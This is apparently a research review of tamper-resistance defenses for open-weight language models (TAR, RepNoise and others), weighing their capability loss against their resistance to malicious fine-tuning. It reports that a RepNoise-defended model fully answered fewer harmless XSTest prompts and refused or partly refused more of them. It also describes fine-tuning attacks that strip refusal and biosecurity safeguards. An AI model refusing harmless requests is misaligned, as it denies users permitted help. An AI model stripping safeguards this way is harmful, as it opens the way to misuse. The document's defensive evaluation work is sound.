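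The experiments used three models of 14 million to about 1 billion parameters. The biology experiments excluded any run that lowered MMLU (without its biology and health questions) by more than 1 point, then compared how much biosecurity knowledge came back after a fixed amount of relearning. Each variant of the method was tuned with a separate automated search over hundreds of training settings, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the differences. With capability loss held nearly fixed, disruption masking accounted for most of the method's advantage over a version of TAR that had only the adversarial stage, without Random Mapping.

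This is good evidence that much of the damage is avoidable, at least in small models. It is much less clear that the damage arises because biology shares representations with other subjects. Sondej and colleagues found that the two directions agree for around half of the weights, as two unrelated gradients would by chance. An arbitrary forget set might send about as many updates the wrong way. Gradient conflict is therefore compatible with both collateral damage and optimization damage. To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the conflict is stronger for biology than for an unrelated target.

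Several methods for ordinary unlearning use the same idea. *GRU* (2025) constrains the forget gradient with the retain gradient and otherwise changes it as little as possible. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) gives retention priority, on the grounds that forgetting should do no harm and that the two goals should not be balanced evenly. *CURE* (2026), which applies unlearning to recommendation systems, cites an analysis that found these conflicts particularly severe in large language models. All three papers address removing knowledge without harming other capabilities, rather than keeping it out during a later attack, so they support the mechanism but don't show how much of TAR's loss it explains.

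### Repair after the defense

Developers can also recover some of the lost capability after tamper-resistance training. For the refusal version of TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 100 steps of tamper-resistance training and then 100 steps of ordinary instruction tuning on Magpie-Align, which was also their retain set. They say they added the instruction tuning to improve the model's benign capabilities.

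The repaired model scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, against 8.1 for the original. MT-Bench scores start at 1, so the model lost about a quarter of the original's score above that minimum. The paper doesn't report the score before the repair, so this loss reflects the whole recipe and probably understates the loss from the defense itself. The paper also doesn't report how well the model resisted attacks before the repair, so readers can't tell whether the repair weakened the safeguard, as even harmless fine-tuning can.

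A related experiment suggests that further training can also help a model trained for knowledge restriction. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two TAR models on economics text for 800 steps and tested them on high-school economics questions from MMLU. The biosecurity model's economics score rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, and its score on the restricted questions stayed at 24.0%. The cybersecurity model's economics score rose from 56.8% to 62.2%, and its score on the restricted questions rose by about a point.

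The models may have recovered economics knowledge that TAR had only disrupted, or they may have learned some economics from the fine-tuning. Recovery would suggest optimization damage, since economics has little to do with biology or hacking. Testing for it would require giving the undefended model the same fine-tuning. If that model improved as much, there would be no sign of recovery.

### Control runs that would separate the causes

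No published study appears to have tested TAR's resistance weight at finer intervals, or to have run the controls that would distinguish collateral damage from optimization damage. Three such controls would be fairly simple to set up.

One option is to train the Random Mapping model on the retain set alone, by setting the resistance weight to zero and keeping the same 750 steps, optimizer and learning rate. This would add the missing point at zero resistance weight to the curve and show how much of the Random Mapping damage the retain loss can repair on its own. A parallel run from the undefended model would also help, because Meta had already tuned that model carefully for conversation, and extra training on other data could make it slightly worse even without a defense.

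Another control is to replace the biology text with a harmless forget set of the same size, for instance text about medieval history. The passages should be of similar length, and the model should initially find them about as easy to predict. If the drop on a task *t* after restricting a subject *s* is roughly

$$\text{drop}(s, t) = p(t) + c(s, t)$$

then *p* is the optimization damage and *c* the collateral damage. On grade-school math, *c* should be close to zero for both biology and medieval history. A similar collapse in both models would therefore point to the procedure. Questions about harmless biology and about other periods of history would measure *c*, because each model should do worse near its own target.

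The existing TAR models provide a rough version of this test. At a weight of 4, retain accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the restricted subject was cybersecurity and by 12.6 when it was biosecurity. At a weight of 3, it fell by 11.7 points for chemical security. The target seems to matter, but the quality and variety of the forget text may also matter, and these differed greatly among the three models. The retain score also leaves out different MMLU subjects for each model. Sondej and colleagues used a harmless target, Python code, but they rejected runs in which the retain loss rose beyond a small limit. Their results therefore show how much resistance a model can gain for a given loss of capability, but not how that loss varies with the target.

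*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) warns that a forget loss may disturb a model's weights more than necessary and so degrade its general abilities. The remaining control tests whether the size of the weight changes explains TAR's decline. A developer could measure how far the defended model's weights have moved from the original, then train a comparison model on harmless data until its weights have moved equally far. If both models get worse by the same amount, the distance is enough to explain the decline, but if TAR's model is much worse, the direction of the changes also matters.

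A random change tends to do less harm than a trained change of equal size, so adding random noise would probably be a misleading comparison, though it would take less compute. Matching only the total distance may also be too coarse. Sondej and colleagues found that changes to some of a model's matrices disrupt its general performance a lot while contributing little to unlearning, so the comparison should match the distance separately for each matrix.

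All of these runs would need several random seeds, and tests with written answers that separate formatting errors from wrong answers.

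## Representation noising and its near-zero reported loss

The TAR developers reported a loss of about 13 points of retain accuracy for their biosecurity model. For RepNoise, Rosati and colleagues reported an average loss of about one point on Llama-2-7B-chat, an older chat model from Meta. The RepNoise figure comes from short-answer tests of one defended model, and the paper's appendices contain at least one much larger loss, so the figure doesn't establish that tamper resistance leaves general capability almost unchanged.

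### How the training works

RepNoise tries to stop an attacker from fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests. Its main training data are 10,000 harmful questions from BeaverTails, a collection that covers 14 categories of harm, such as violent crime. Each question has two answers. One is harmful, and the other is a refusal or other safe reply that Llama-2-7B-chat itself wrote. The training loss has three terms:

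$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the safe answers, so reducing it keeps the model good at writing them. The ascent loss is the same loss on the harmful answers. It has a minus sign in the total, so reducing the total makes the model worse at predicting those answers (gradient ascent). The noise loss measures how far the model's activations on harmful answers are from random draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

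Ascent alone can leave the activations on harmful text largely intact and damage mainly the last step from activations to words, which an attacker can quickly retrain. The noise loss is meant to damage the activations themselves. If a layer's activations carried no information about the text, later layers could not recover it.

In theory, the noise loss is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Rosati and colleagues don't know the true distribution of the harmful activations and have only samples from it. They therefore substitute maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which they can estimate from samples. In its standard form,

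$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[k(n,n')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,n)]$$

where *z* and *z′* are activations on harmful text, *n* and *n′* are draws of noise, and *k* is a similarity score that is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for distant ones. If the activations have the same distribution as the noise, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

This substitution weakens the theoretical argument. MMD compares the activations as a group with the noise as a group. If the model gave every harmful sentence its own fixed vector, and the vectors together looked like Gaussian draws, the MMD would be close to zero. Each vector would still identify its sentence, so no information would be lost. TAR's Random Mapping stage deliberately does something similar with individual tokens, and when the developers used that stage alone, attacks recovered much of the restricted knowledge.

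Rosati and colleagues apply the noise and ascent losses at every layer. For the ascent loss, they feed each layer's activations into the model's output layer and measure how well the model would predict the harmful answer if it stopped there. This loss can grow large enough to outweigh the others, so they use its logarithm. The gradient of log ℓ is the gradient of ℓ divided by ℓ, so the same raw gradient has a tenth of the effect at a loss of 20 that it has at a loss of 2. This reduces the risk of runaway ascent, one of the likely sources of optimization damage.

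Rosati and colleagues also mask the tokens that the harmful and safe examples in a pair share, leaving them out of the noise and ascent losses. Both examples begin with the same question, which the model has to understand to refuse properly. Applying the two losses to the question would scramble the model's representation of text that the stability loss depends on.

### The stability criterion and the benchmark scores

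Rosati and colleagues define stability as

$$f(M_\theta, D_{\text{ref}}) \approx f(M^*_\theta, D_{\text{ref}})$$

where *M* is the original model, *M\** is the defended model before any attack, *D*-ref is a harmless reference dataset or task, and *f* is a capability score. The definition doesn't specify how close the two scores must be or which tasks to use, so whether a model passes depends a lot on the choice of tests. They chose these:

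| Test | What the model has to do | Original | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer questions on 57 subjects | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| ARC (easy set) | Answer school science questions | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the most sensible continuation of a passage | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Winogrande | Work out which of two words fits a sentence | 0.66 | 0.66 |

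Corrected for chance, the MMLU loss is (46 − 45) / (46 − 25), or about 5% of the original model's above-chance accuracy. The two released TAR models lost about 25%. The paper rounds the RepNoise scores to the nearest percentage point and gives no error bars, so the unrounded difference on MMLU could be anything from zero to 2 points. ARC-Easy has about 2,400 test questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the 2-point fall there could be partly chance.

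None of these tests requires a long written answer. TruthfulQA has a version with written answers, but they are usually about a sentence long, and the other tests only require the model to choose the correct option. The table includes no test like GSM8K, which the TAR models failed almost completely, so these results can't rule out damage to the model's writing or step-by-step reasoning.

### Written answers in the appendices

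In five of the paper's other experiments, the model does have to write, turning a short description into structured data such as the name and release year of a video game. The score is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with a reference answer. Before any further fine-tuning, the original model scored between 0.06 and 0.23 on the five tasks, and the defended model scored the same or slightly higher on each.

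These scores are weak evidence of stability because they were so low before fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues chose tasks that the model did badly on to see whether it could still learn them. After fine-tuning, the two models' scores were within 0.01 of each other on all five tasks, reaching 0.83 on the video game task, so the defended model could still learn harmless tasks. But the training sets had between about 5,000 and 63,000 examples, enough to repair some earlier damage in the process.

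The result was worse on XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request to define a bomb. GPT-4 classifies each response as a full answer, a refusal, or a mix of the two.

| Reply to a harmless prompt | Original (%) | RepNoise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 88.1 | 71.4 |
| Partial refusal | 4.0 | 17.3 |
| Refusal | 8.0 | 11.3 |

Rosati and colleagues describe the increase in refusals as small but statistically significant, and conclude that RepNoise could make models overcautious. Full answers fell by nearly 17 points, far more than the drop on any benchmark in their capability table. This drop counts as capability loss here because a safeguard against harmful requests isn't meant to affect harmless ones.

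The exact percentages also can't come from all 250 prompts. The only totals up to 250 that fit them are 151 replies for the original model and 133 for the defended one, so the evaluators seem to have left out many replies. The paper doesn't explain why. If more of the defended model's replies were left out because GPT-4 couldn't interpret them, the real loss would be larger than reported.

A large drop in performance close to the target and almost none further away is consistent with collateral damage, but the noise and ascent losses may not be the cause. The stability loss trains the model on 10,000 safe replies to harmful questions, many of them refusals, and this alone could make it refuse too often. Rosati and colleagues trained a comparison model only on refusals, which did not protect it against fine-tuning, but they report no XSTest results for it. Scores on two other tests close to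 the target, one on moral judgment and one on social bias, changed by only 0.01, and neither test requires the model to write a reply.

### The MT-Bench score of 6.2

Tamirisa and colleagues tested RepNoise on MT-Bench, which requires written replies. RepNoise scored 6.2, compared with 8.1 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 6.3 for the refusal version of TAR in the same table. On a quick reading, RepNoise seems to have lost 1.9 points, about as much as TAR.

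That reading is wrong because the RepNoise model started as Llama-2-7B, from an earlier generation of Meta's models, so most of the difference from 8.1 could have existed before anyone applied a defense. The right comparison is with the undefended Llama-2-7B-chat, graded by the same judge, but Tamirisa and colleagues don't report that score. If it were 6.3, RepNoise would have lowered the score by only 0.1. If it were 7.0, the model would have lost 0.8 of the 6 points above the minimum grade, or about 13%. The score of 6.2 shows that the defended model could hold a reasonable conversation, which is evidence against a general collapse in its writing, but it is little help in judging whether the model got somewhat worse.

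For the same reason, the nearly equal scores for TAR and RepNoise don't show that the two defenses cost the same.

### Changing the strength of the defense

Rosati and colleagues varied many parts of the training and measured how well each version resisted attack. Their harmfulness score is the average output, from 0 to 1, of a classifier applied to the model's answers to harmful questions. Lower scores mean more resistance. The figures below are for the strongest attack in their main comparison, which fine-tuned the model on 10,000 harmful examples at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ (the learning rate sets the size of each update).

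| Version | Harmfulness after attack |
|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.73 |
| RepNoise, main settings | 0.12 |
| Without the noise loss | 0.71 |
| Without the ascent loss | 0.74 |
| Without masking the question | 0.74 |
| Without layer-by-layer ascent | 0.65 |
| β = 0.0001 instead of 0.001 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.38 |
| β = 4 | 0.65 |
| Defense learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
| Two passes through the data instead of one | 0.78 |
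| 1,000 training pairs instead of 10,000 | 0.73 |
| 2,500 training pairs | 0.68 |
| 5,000 training pairs | 0.00 |

Representation noising depends on both its noise loss and its ascent loss. Without the noise loss, the model resisted the weakest attack as well as the full version but failed against the strongest. Without the ascent loss, it did worse on the weakest attack than an undefended model, scoring 0.77 compared with 0.47 (higher is worse). Rosati and colleagues suggest that noising alone removes irrelevant detail from the activations, which could make the harmful task easier to learn.

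Leaving out the mask made results erratic. One attack with 1,000 examples raised harmfulness to 0.67, while the same attack with 10,000 left it at 0.00. Rosati and colleagues say training is less stable without the mask because the losses push the activations on the question in contradictory directions. They don't report whether the models trained without it lost more capability.

They report benchmark scores for only one of the defended models in the table above, the one with the main settings. They chose those settings by searching over loss weights, learning rates and training lengths. The results also depended on the random seed, which fixes the order of the data and other random choices. With either of two other seeds, harmfulness after the strongest attack was at least 0.75. The capability scores therefore describe one successful run of a method that often fails, and other runs may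 have lost more capability or less.

RepNoise also has no clear equivalent of TAR's resistance weight, so it is hard to say which setting represents defense strength. The weight β works well at 0.001 and badly on either side of it. It is also unclear which loss β is meant to multiply. In the equation it multiplies the ascent loss, but in the paper's algorithm it multiplies the noise loss, and different appendices follow different versions.

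The number of training pairs is the closest thing to a simple measure of strength, since more pairs generally gave more resistance. But a harmfulness score of zero can mean that the attack broke the model, because the classifier gives garbled text a low score. In a separate set of attacks on the same model, Rosati and colleagues marked several zeros as cases where the attacked model no longer wrote fluently. The paper doesn't report capability at 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 pairs before any attack, which would show whether the capability loss grows with the number of pairs.

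The results on other models have the same gap. Rosati and colleagues also applied RepNoise to Llama-2-13B-chat and to four Qwen 1.5 chat models from Alibaba with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After the attacks, harmfulness was at most 0.12 for the defended models and between 0.50 and 0.79 for the undefended ones. But the best defense learning rate for these models was 1 × 10⁻³, 50 times the rate for Llama-2-7B-chat. Updates that large could easily damage unrelated abilities, and the paper has no capability benchmarks for any of the five models. Rosati and colleagues do report that very low harmfulness scores in these experiments often came from models whose output became incoherent during the attack.

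A recent survey by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, says that experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat and the Qwen models show virtually no difference from the undefended baseline on capability benchmarks. The RepNoise paper reports those benchmarks only for Llama-2-7B-chat. Li and colleagues also ran their own experiments on some attacks and defenses, but this statement summarizes the RepNoise paper, so it isn't independent confirmation.

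### A gentler method or a smaller change

Even if the one-point loss is accurate, it could mean either that RepNoise removes harmful abilities with less damage to general capability than other methods do, or that it removes less of those abilities.

The masking and the logarithm both support the first explanation, since they reduce known sources of damage. The stability loss may also disturb the model relatively little because the same model wrote the safe answers. Representation noising's updates were not obviously smaller than TAR's. At 8 pairs per step, 10,000 pairs take 1,250 steps, with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. TAR's adversarial stage used 750 steps at the same learning rate. The comparison is rough because the optimizers and schedules differ, but it suggests that if representation noising does less damage, the reason is the direction of its updates rather than their size.

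The retain data can't explain much of the result. The stability loss uses only safe replies to harmful questions, with no general science, mathematics or code, so it does little to directly protect the abilities that MMLU tests. Those abilities probably survived because the other two losses posed little risk to them.

One reason for RepNoise's near-zero reported loss may be that it tries to prevent a behavior, answering harmful requests, that ordinary benchmarks hardly test. Even complete success might barely lower MMLU scores. By contrast, to restrict biosecurity knowledge, TAR has to make the model worse at a whole subject that overlaps with ordinary biology.

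The evidence that RepNoise removes less is stronger, though. In independent tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, the average success rate of harmful requests rose from 18.8% to 74.5% across five fine-tuning attacks. An experiment in the original paper suggests why. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the defended model on 100 harmful questions from HEx-PHI, which the defense had not used. After roughly 50 updates, harmfulness reached 0.74, about the same as for an undefended model after the main attacks. The same procedure with 100 BeaverTails questions left it at 0.06. Most of the model's ability to give harmful answers must have been easy to recover, as long as the attacker's data differed a little from the defender's.

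The defense covered more than the exact examples in its training data. When Rosati and colleagues left whole categories of harm, such as crime or violence, out of that data and then attacked with those categories, harmfulness stayed at 0.14 or below. But the attack questions still came from BeaverTails, so they shared their sources and format with the training data.

They also looked for harmful information inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether a text is harmful. If RepNoise had removed most of that information, the probe should have done much worse on the defended model. With the main settings, its accuracy fell by an average of only 0.003, which was not statistically significant. It fell significantly in an earlier model with β = 4, but that setting resisted the strongest attack much less well. This is some evidence against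 the theory that RepNoise works by removing harmful information. However, a probe doesn't measure the ability to write harmful answers, and a model needs to recognize a harmful request in order to refuse it.

The small loss seems to reflect the narrowness of the defense, so it doesn't prove that broad tamper resistance would reduce capability as little. Rosati and colleagues extended the defense with 230 other HEx-PHI questions, and harmfulness after the HEx-PHI attack fell to 0.01, but they did not rerun the capability benchmarks on the extended model. Developers could test whether the loss stays near one point as the protection becomes broader by adding new sources of harmful questions in this way and measuring capability each time, including with long written answers.

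## Many defenses compared on the same benchmarks

The losses reported for RepNoise and TAR come from different base models, safeguards and tests, so they can't show which defense does more damage. Three groups have since each tested many defenses on a single set of benchmarks. TAR does badly in all three comparisons, two of which also include something close to the control runs that the TAR paper lacked.

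### The released TAR model on MMLU-Pro

Hossain and colleagues tested five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using weights released by each defense's developers. Before any attack, the TAR model answered about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The other four defended models scored at least 40%.

Those four models were trained with gentler methods. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, disrupts the activations behind harmful answers. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains the model to behave safely while its activations are under attack, and ReFAT does the same with a simulated attack on the activations behind refusals. Contrastive representation learning (CRL) pulls the activations on different harmful prompts close together, so that the model can't give a detailed answer to any one of them. Although these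 methods caused only small capability losses, they added very little tamper resistance. After malicious fine-tuning, all four models refused harmful requests about as rarely as the undefended model, which refused 10%. The TAR model still refused 38%.

With chance at about 10%, the TAR model lost

$$\frac{45 - 18}{45 - 10} \approx 77\%$$

of the undefended model's above-chance accuracy. The two released biosecurity models lost only about a quarter on the original MMLU, where the evaluators read the answer from letter probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, the model has to write out its reasoning and then give a letter.

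Part of the 27-point fall comes from answer format. The models were told to answer with a letter, but in 22% of its responses the TAR model wrote out the text of an option without the letter, which the undefended model never did. The grading program searches for a letter, so it marked all of these responses wrong. When Hossain and colleagues had another language model grade the responses, given the question and options, the TAR model's score rose to 24%. By this measure, format accounts for 6 points of the fall and wrong answers for the other 21, although the paper's main text attributes 8 points to format. Even at 24%, the model has lost 60% of its above-chance accuracy.

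The same figures suggest that the model's failure to follow the format was largely separate from its failure to answer questions correctly. If the 6 recovered points all came from the 22% of responses without a letter, about 27% of those responses were correct, compared with about 23% (18 out of every 78) of the responses with a letter.

Regrading can't show why the remaining answers were wrong. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may have garbled a step of its written reasoning and continued from the error. The 60% loss falls between the released v2 model's losses on MMLU (26%) and GSM8K (94%), which would make sense if the damage grows with the amount of text the model has to write. But MMLU-Pro is also harder than MMLU, and a weakened model may fail hard questions first.

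It is also unclear which TAR model Hossain and colleagues tested. They call it only Llama-3-8B-TAR, and the TAR developers released a refusal model as well as the biosecurity ones. The model's durable refusals suggest it was the refusal version, as does the use of TamperBench, the paper's new benchmark, which tests refusal safeguards. But Hossain and colleagues compare the model's fall with the MMLU loss that Tamirisa and colleagues reported for the biosecurity model.

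If it was the biosecurity model, a little of the loss was intended, because biology is one of MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects. But if each subject had the same number of questions, even dropping from a perfect score to zero in biology would lower the overall score by only 7 points. If it was the refusal model, the result is more surprising, because the developers had given that model 100 steps of repair training and reported a loss only on MT-Bench.

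### Seven defenses retrained from scratch

Released models can differ in how carefully they were made, so Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses themselves. They applied each defense to Llama-3-8B (which has no chat training), Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, mostly with the default settings from the original papers.

| Defense | What the training does |
|---|---|
| Booster | Reduces how much a single step of harmful fine-tuning would improve the model's harmful answers |
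| CRL | Pulls the activations on different harmful prompts close together |
| CTRL | Rewrites the training answers so that they are easier to predict, on the theory that safe answers usually are |
| RSN-Tune | Adjusts only neurons that respond to harmful prompts and matter little for general tasks |
| SDD | Teaches the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful prompts |
| T-Vaccine | Runs safety training on selected layers while perturbing their activations in a harmful direction |
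| TAR | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks |

CTRL and T-Vaccine did the most obvious damage, reducing MMLU-Pro accuracy on the two Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%. Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score by 14 points.

The models that lost capability gained little resistance to tampering. The harmfulness score in these tests runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. Averaged over malicious attacks, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85. The CTRL and T-Vaccine models still scored at least 0.70, despite losing nearly all their measured capability. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of the undefended models on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Retrained TAR lowered the score to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. A method that preserves capability but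 adds no resistance can't show how much capability is lost by adding resistance, so only TAR's loss here could count as the effect of a working defense, and TAR reduced harmfulness only slightly.

Even a modest fall in harmfulness can come from lower capability rather than greater safety. After malicious attacks, the undefended Qwen3-0.6B-Base had a harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. The two refused about equally often, at 12% and 10%. The small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. A defense that made a large model write like a small one would therefore also appear to make it safer.

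### Fine-tuning without the defense

CTRL rewrites the answers in a mixture of three public datasets (Alpaca, Dolly and BeaverTails) and fine-tunes the model on the result, but the rewriting had little to do with the collapse. Hossain and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same mixture without the rewriting. When the prompt included a few solved examples, as it normally does in their MMLU-Pro test, both models repeated the answer to one of the examples instead of answering the new question. Without examples, the CTRL model scored 8% and the other scored 3%.

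The comparison removes the defense but keeps the rest of the training, and the capability loss remains. This is about as direct as evidence of optimization damage gets in the literature on these defenses. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the training settings or data sources may need changing. They had already cut the training from 50 passes through the data to 5, because 50 made the model forget too much of what it had learned before.

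The result may not apply to TAR or T-Vaccine, which train differently. But it shows that a large fall in capability after a defense is not by itself evidence that the defense caused it. A developer can check whether it did fairly easily, by running the same training without the defensive part.

The usual checks can also miss damage this large. When Hossain and colleagues tested their version of CTRL on the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model stayed about as helpful by the method's own grading scheme, but its MMLU-Pro score fell a long way. The T-Vaccine paper measured harmless abilities by fine-tuning the defended model on a task and then testing it on the same task. Hossain and colleagues' replication with Llama-2-7B scored 91.2% on such a test. As with RepNoise's fine-tuning tasks, a high score after fine-tuning is weak evidence of how capable the model would be when the developer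 released it.

### What a score near chance can show

An MMLU-Pro score between 7% and 9% is better read as a sign that the test is no longer a valid measure of the model than as a total loss of the abilities it tests.

Hossain and colleagues report an MMLU-Pro sample of 140 questions in one version of the paper and 560 in another. With 140 questions, guessing would usually score between about 5% and 15%, so these scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. The 3% after plain fine-tuning is clearly lower. A model that always gave a valid letter would rarely score that low, even if it knew nothing, so many of the responses must have contained no usable answer. Scores well below chance usually result from a failure of format or fluency.

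Scores close to chance are more ambiguous. When the CTRL model copied the answer to a solved example, it gave a valid letter, which would match the correct one about a tenth of the time. Asking another language model to grade the responses wouldn't help, because the copied response answers a different question and is therefore wrong. So the score doesn't measure how much the model still knows about law or chemistry.

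Removing the examples from the prompt showed that copying was only part of the problem. The CTRL model then repeated the word "assistant" or the list of options, or gave wrong answers. About 20% of its responses included phrases such as "Rewritten response", which must have leaked from the instructions that CTRL uses to rewrite its training data. With examples in the prompt, the T-Vaccine model had also copied them or stopped before giving an answer. Without them, it scored 7%, refusing many harmless questions and getting others wrong. Excessive refusal makes the model less useful, but it is probably easier to repair than missing knowledge.

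Scoring the same models by letter probabilities would help separate these cases. If the CTRL model still ranked the correct letter first on 40% of the questions, most of its knowledge would have survived, and the damage would be in how it writes. An existing comparison of this kind for the TAR biosecurity models showed a much smaller loss by letter probabilities than in written answers.

### Searching for better settings

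Default settings may suit the models in the original papers better than they suit newer models. Hossain and colleagues therefore searched for better settings for two defenses, Booster and TAR-V. TAR-V, another group's version of TAR, differs a lot from the original. Its simulated attacker takes one training step, compared with 64 in TAR.

The search used a deliberately weak attack, with few training steps and mostly harmless data. For each base model, the researchers found the strongest version of this attack against the undefended model and held it fixed. They then trained 30 defended models with different learning rates, amounts of data, numbers of passes and other settings, and kept the one that was least harmful after the attack. They attacked that model again with the weak attack and a full-strength one.

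Although the selection did not take capability into account, the selected models lost less of it than the default models in five of the six combinations of defense and base model. Booster's loss on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 14 points to 8, and TAR-V's loss on Llama-3-8B fell from 13 points to 7.

Tuning also improved resistance to the weak attack, lowering the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Booster on Qwen3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.41 for Booster on Llama-3-8B, and from 0.39 to 0.22 for TAR-V on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength attack, every model scored at least 0.82, regardless of its settings.

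These results suggest that the default settings were inefficient, at least on these models. When the search looked for more resistance, capability and resistance often seemed to improve together, while the target of the defense stayed the same. If capability loss were simply a consequence of resistance, the search should have increased it. The pattern would fit well with damage from the optimization itself, such as a learning rate so high that it could harm unrelated abilities without making the safeguard more durable.

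The evidence has some weaknesses. With 140 questions, the standard error of a score near 45% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{140}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 points. For the difference between two such scores it is about 6 points, or somewhat less if both models answered the same questions. An improvement of 6 points is therefore only about one standard error (or two with 560 questions), and the two examples may be among the best of the six. If tuning made no difference, an improvement in at least five of six cases would still happen about 11% of the time.

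The quoted improvements in capability and resistance also come from different pairings of defense and base model, so they can't be combined to estimate how much capability is lost per point of resistance gained. Because no defense worked against the strong attack, the search suggests at most that developers can avoid some of the capability loss from a weak defense. It doesn't show that a strong defense could cause little capability loss. A search that also rewarded capability would probably find still smaller losses and would be a more natural choice for a developer who intends to release the model.

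### Abilities that MMLU-Pro misses

The large losses in this benchmark are far outside the sampling error. Even with 140 questions, TAR's 27-point fall is about five standard errors. The only support for treating MMLU-Pro as a measure of general capability comes from models tested after attacks.

Hossain and colleagues found 79–89% agreement between MMLU-Pro and four other tests, but they used only the 28 combinations of model and attack in which the MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, so these rates could easily be off by 10 points.

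Scores on three other tests tracked MMLU-Pro scores less closely. Scores on WMDP and on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, tended to fall when MMLU-Pro scores fell, but by smaller amounts. Scores on LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research skills such as designing protocols, showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro scores. This matters for biosecurity defenses because their collateral damage should be worst in biology research. A defended model could keep its MMLU-Pro score and still be much less useful to a biologist.

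### Eight methods with the same forget set

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose hazardous biology knowledge. All eight used the same 1,600 passages from WMDP's forget set, and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia as the retain set. The training procedure therefore varied while the target and most of the data stayed the same, whereas the control discussed earlier for TAR kept the method and changed the target.

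TAR, RepNoise, RMU and representation rerouting have come up already. Gradient difference (GradDiff) is a simple method that makes the model worse at predicting the forget set and better at predicting the retain set. ELM trains the model to write about the forbidden subject as a non-expert would, and PB&J projects activations. The eighth method combines RMU with latent adversarial training.

Che and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, AGIEval (multiple-choice questions from exams written for people) and MT-Bench. The table gives MT-Bench scores on the usual ten-point scale. The last two columns show accuracy on the biosecurity part of WMDP before tampering and after the most effective attack.

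| Method | MMLU (%) | AGIEval (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) | Biosecurity before (%) | Biosecurity after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 64 | 41 | 7.8 | 70 | 71 |
| GradDiff | 52 | 32 | 1.3 | 25 | 67 |
| TAR | 54 | 31 | 1.2 | 28 | 36 |
| RepNoise | 59 | 37 | 7.1 | 29 | 65 |
| RMU | 59 | 42 | 6.8 | 26 | 57 |
| RMU with LAT | 60 | 39 | 7.1 | 32 | 64 |
| ELM | 59 | 37 | 7.6 | 24 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 61 | 44 | 7.6 | 26 | 66 |
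| PB&J | 63 | 40 | 7.8 | 31 | 64 |

Before tampering, every method had reduced biosecurity accuracy to between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Their effects on general ability varied widely. PB&J left the MT-Bench score unchanged, and ELM and representation rerouting lowered it by 0.2, while TAR and GradDiff reduced it almost to the minimum of 1. Che and colleagues read some of the output from the TAR and GradDiff models and concluded that poor fluency was the main problem.

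Suppressing this knowledge does not necessarily damage a model's writing, since not all eight models showed the damage. The collapse must therefore come from how TAR and GradDiff train. It does not require simulated attacks, because GradDiff uses none and its model was as badly damaged as TAR's. GradDiff also gave almost no protection, with its biosecurity score returning to 67% after tampering. A likely cause of the damage is gradient ascent, which GradDiff uses in its plainest form.

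One serious objection to reading the table as proof that the damage is avoidable is that TAR was also the only method whose biosecurity score stayed low after tampering, at 36%. The other methods seem to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it, since a short round of fine-tuning brought most of it back. Perhaps durable removal requires changes deep enough to damage the model's writing, and the seven less damaging methods avoided this because they didn't durably remove the knowledge. GradDiff shows that a method can damage the model's writing without achieving durable removal, but no row in the table shows durable removal in a fluent model. Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness "unremarkable" for this reason.

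RepNoise lowered the model's MMLU score by 5 points here, compared with one point in the paper that introduced it. The 5-point loss is about 13% of the model's above-chance accuracy, and on MT-Bench the model lost about 10% of its points above the minimum. The earlier paper used an older Llama model and defended it against giving harmful answers, whereas this model had to lose a whole area of knowledge. The larger loss supports the suspicion that the original loss was small partly because the defense was narrow. Tampering still brought the biosecurity score back to 65%.

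### How much depends on the written test

Che and colleagues ranked the models by an unlearning score:

$$S = \frac{(\text{biosecurity accuracy lost}) - (\text{utility lost})}{(\text{original biosecurity accuracy}) - (\text{chance level})}$$

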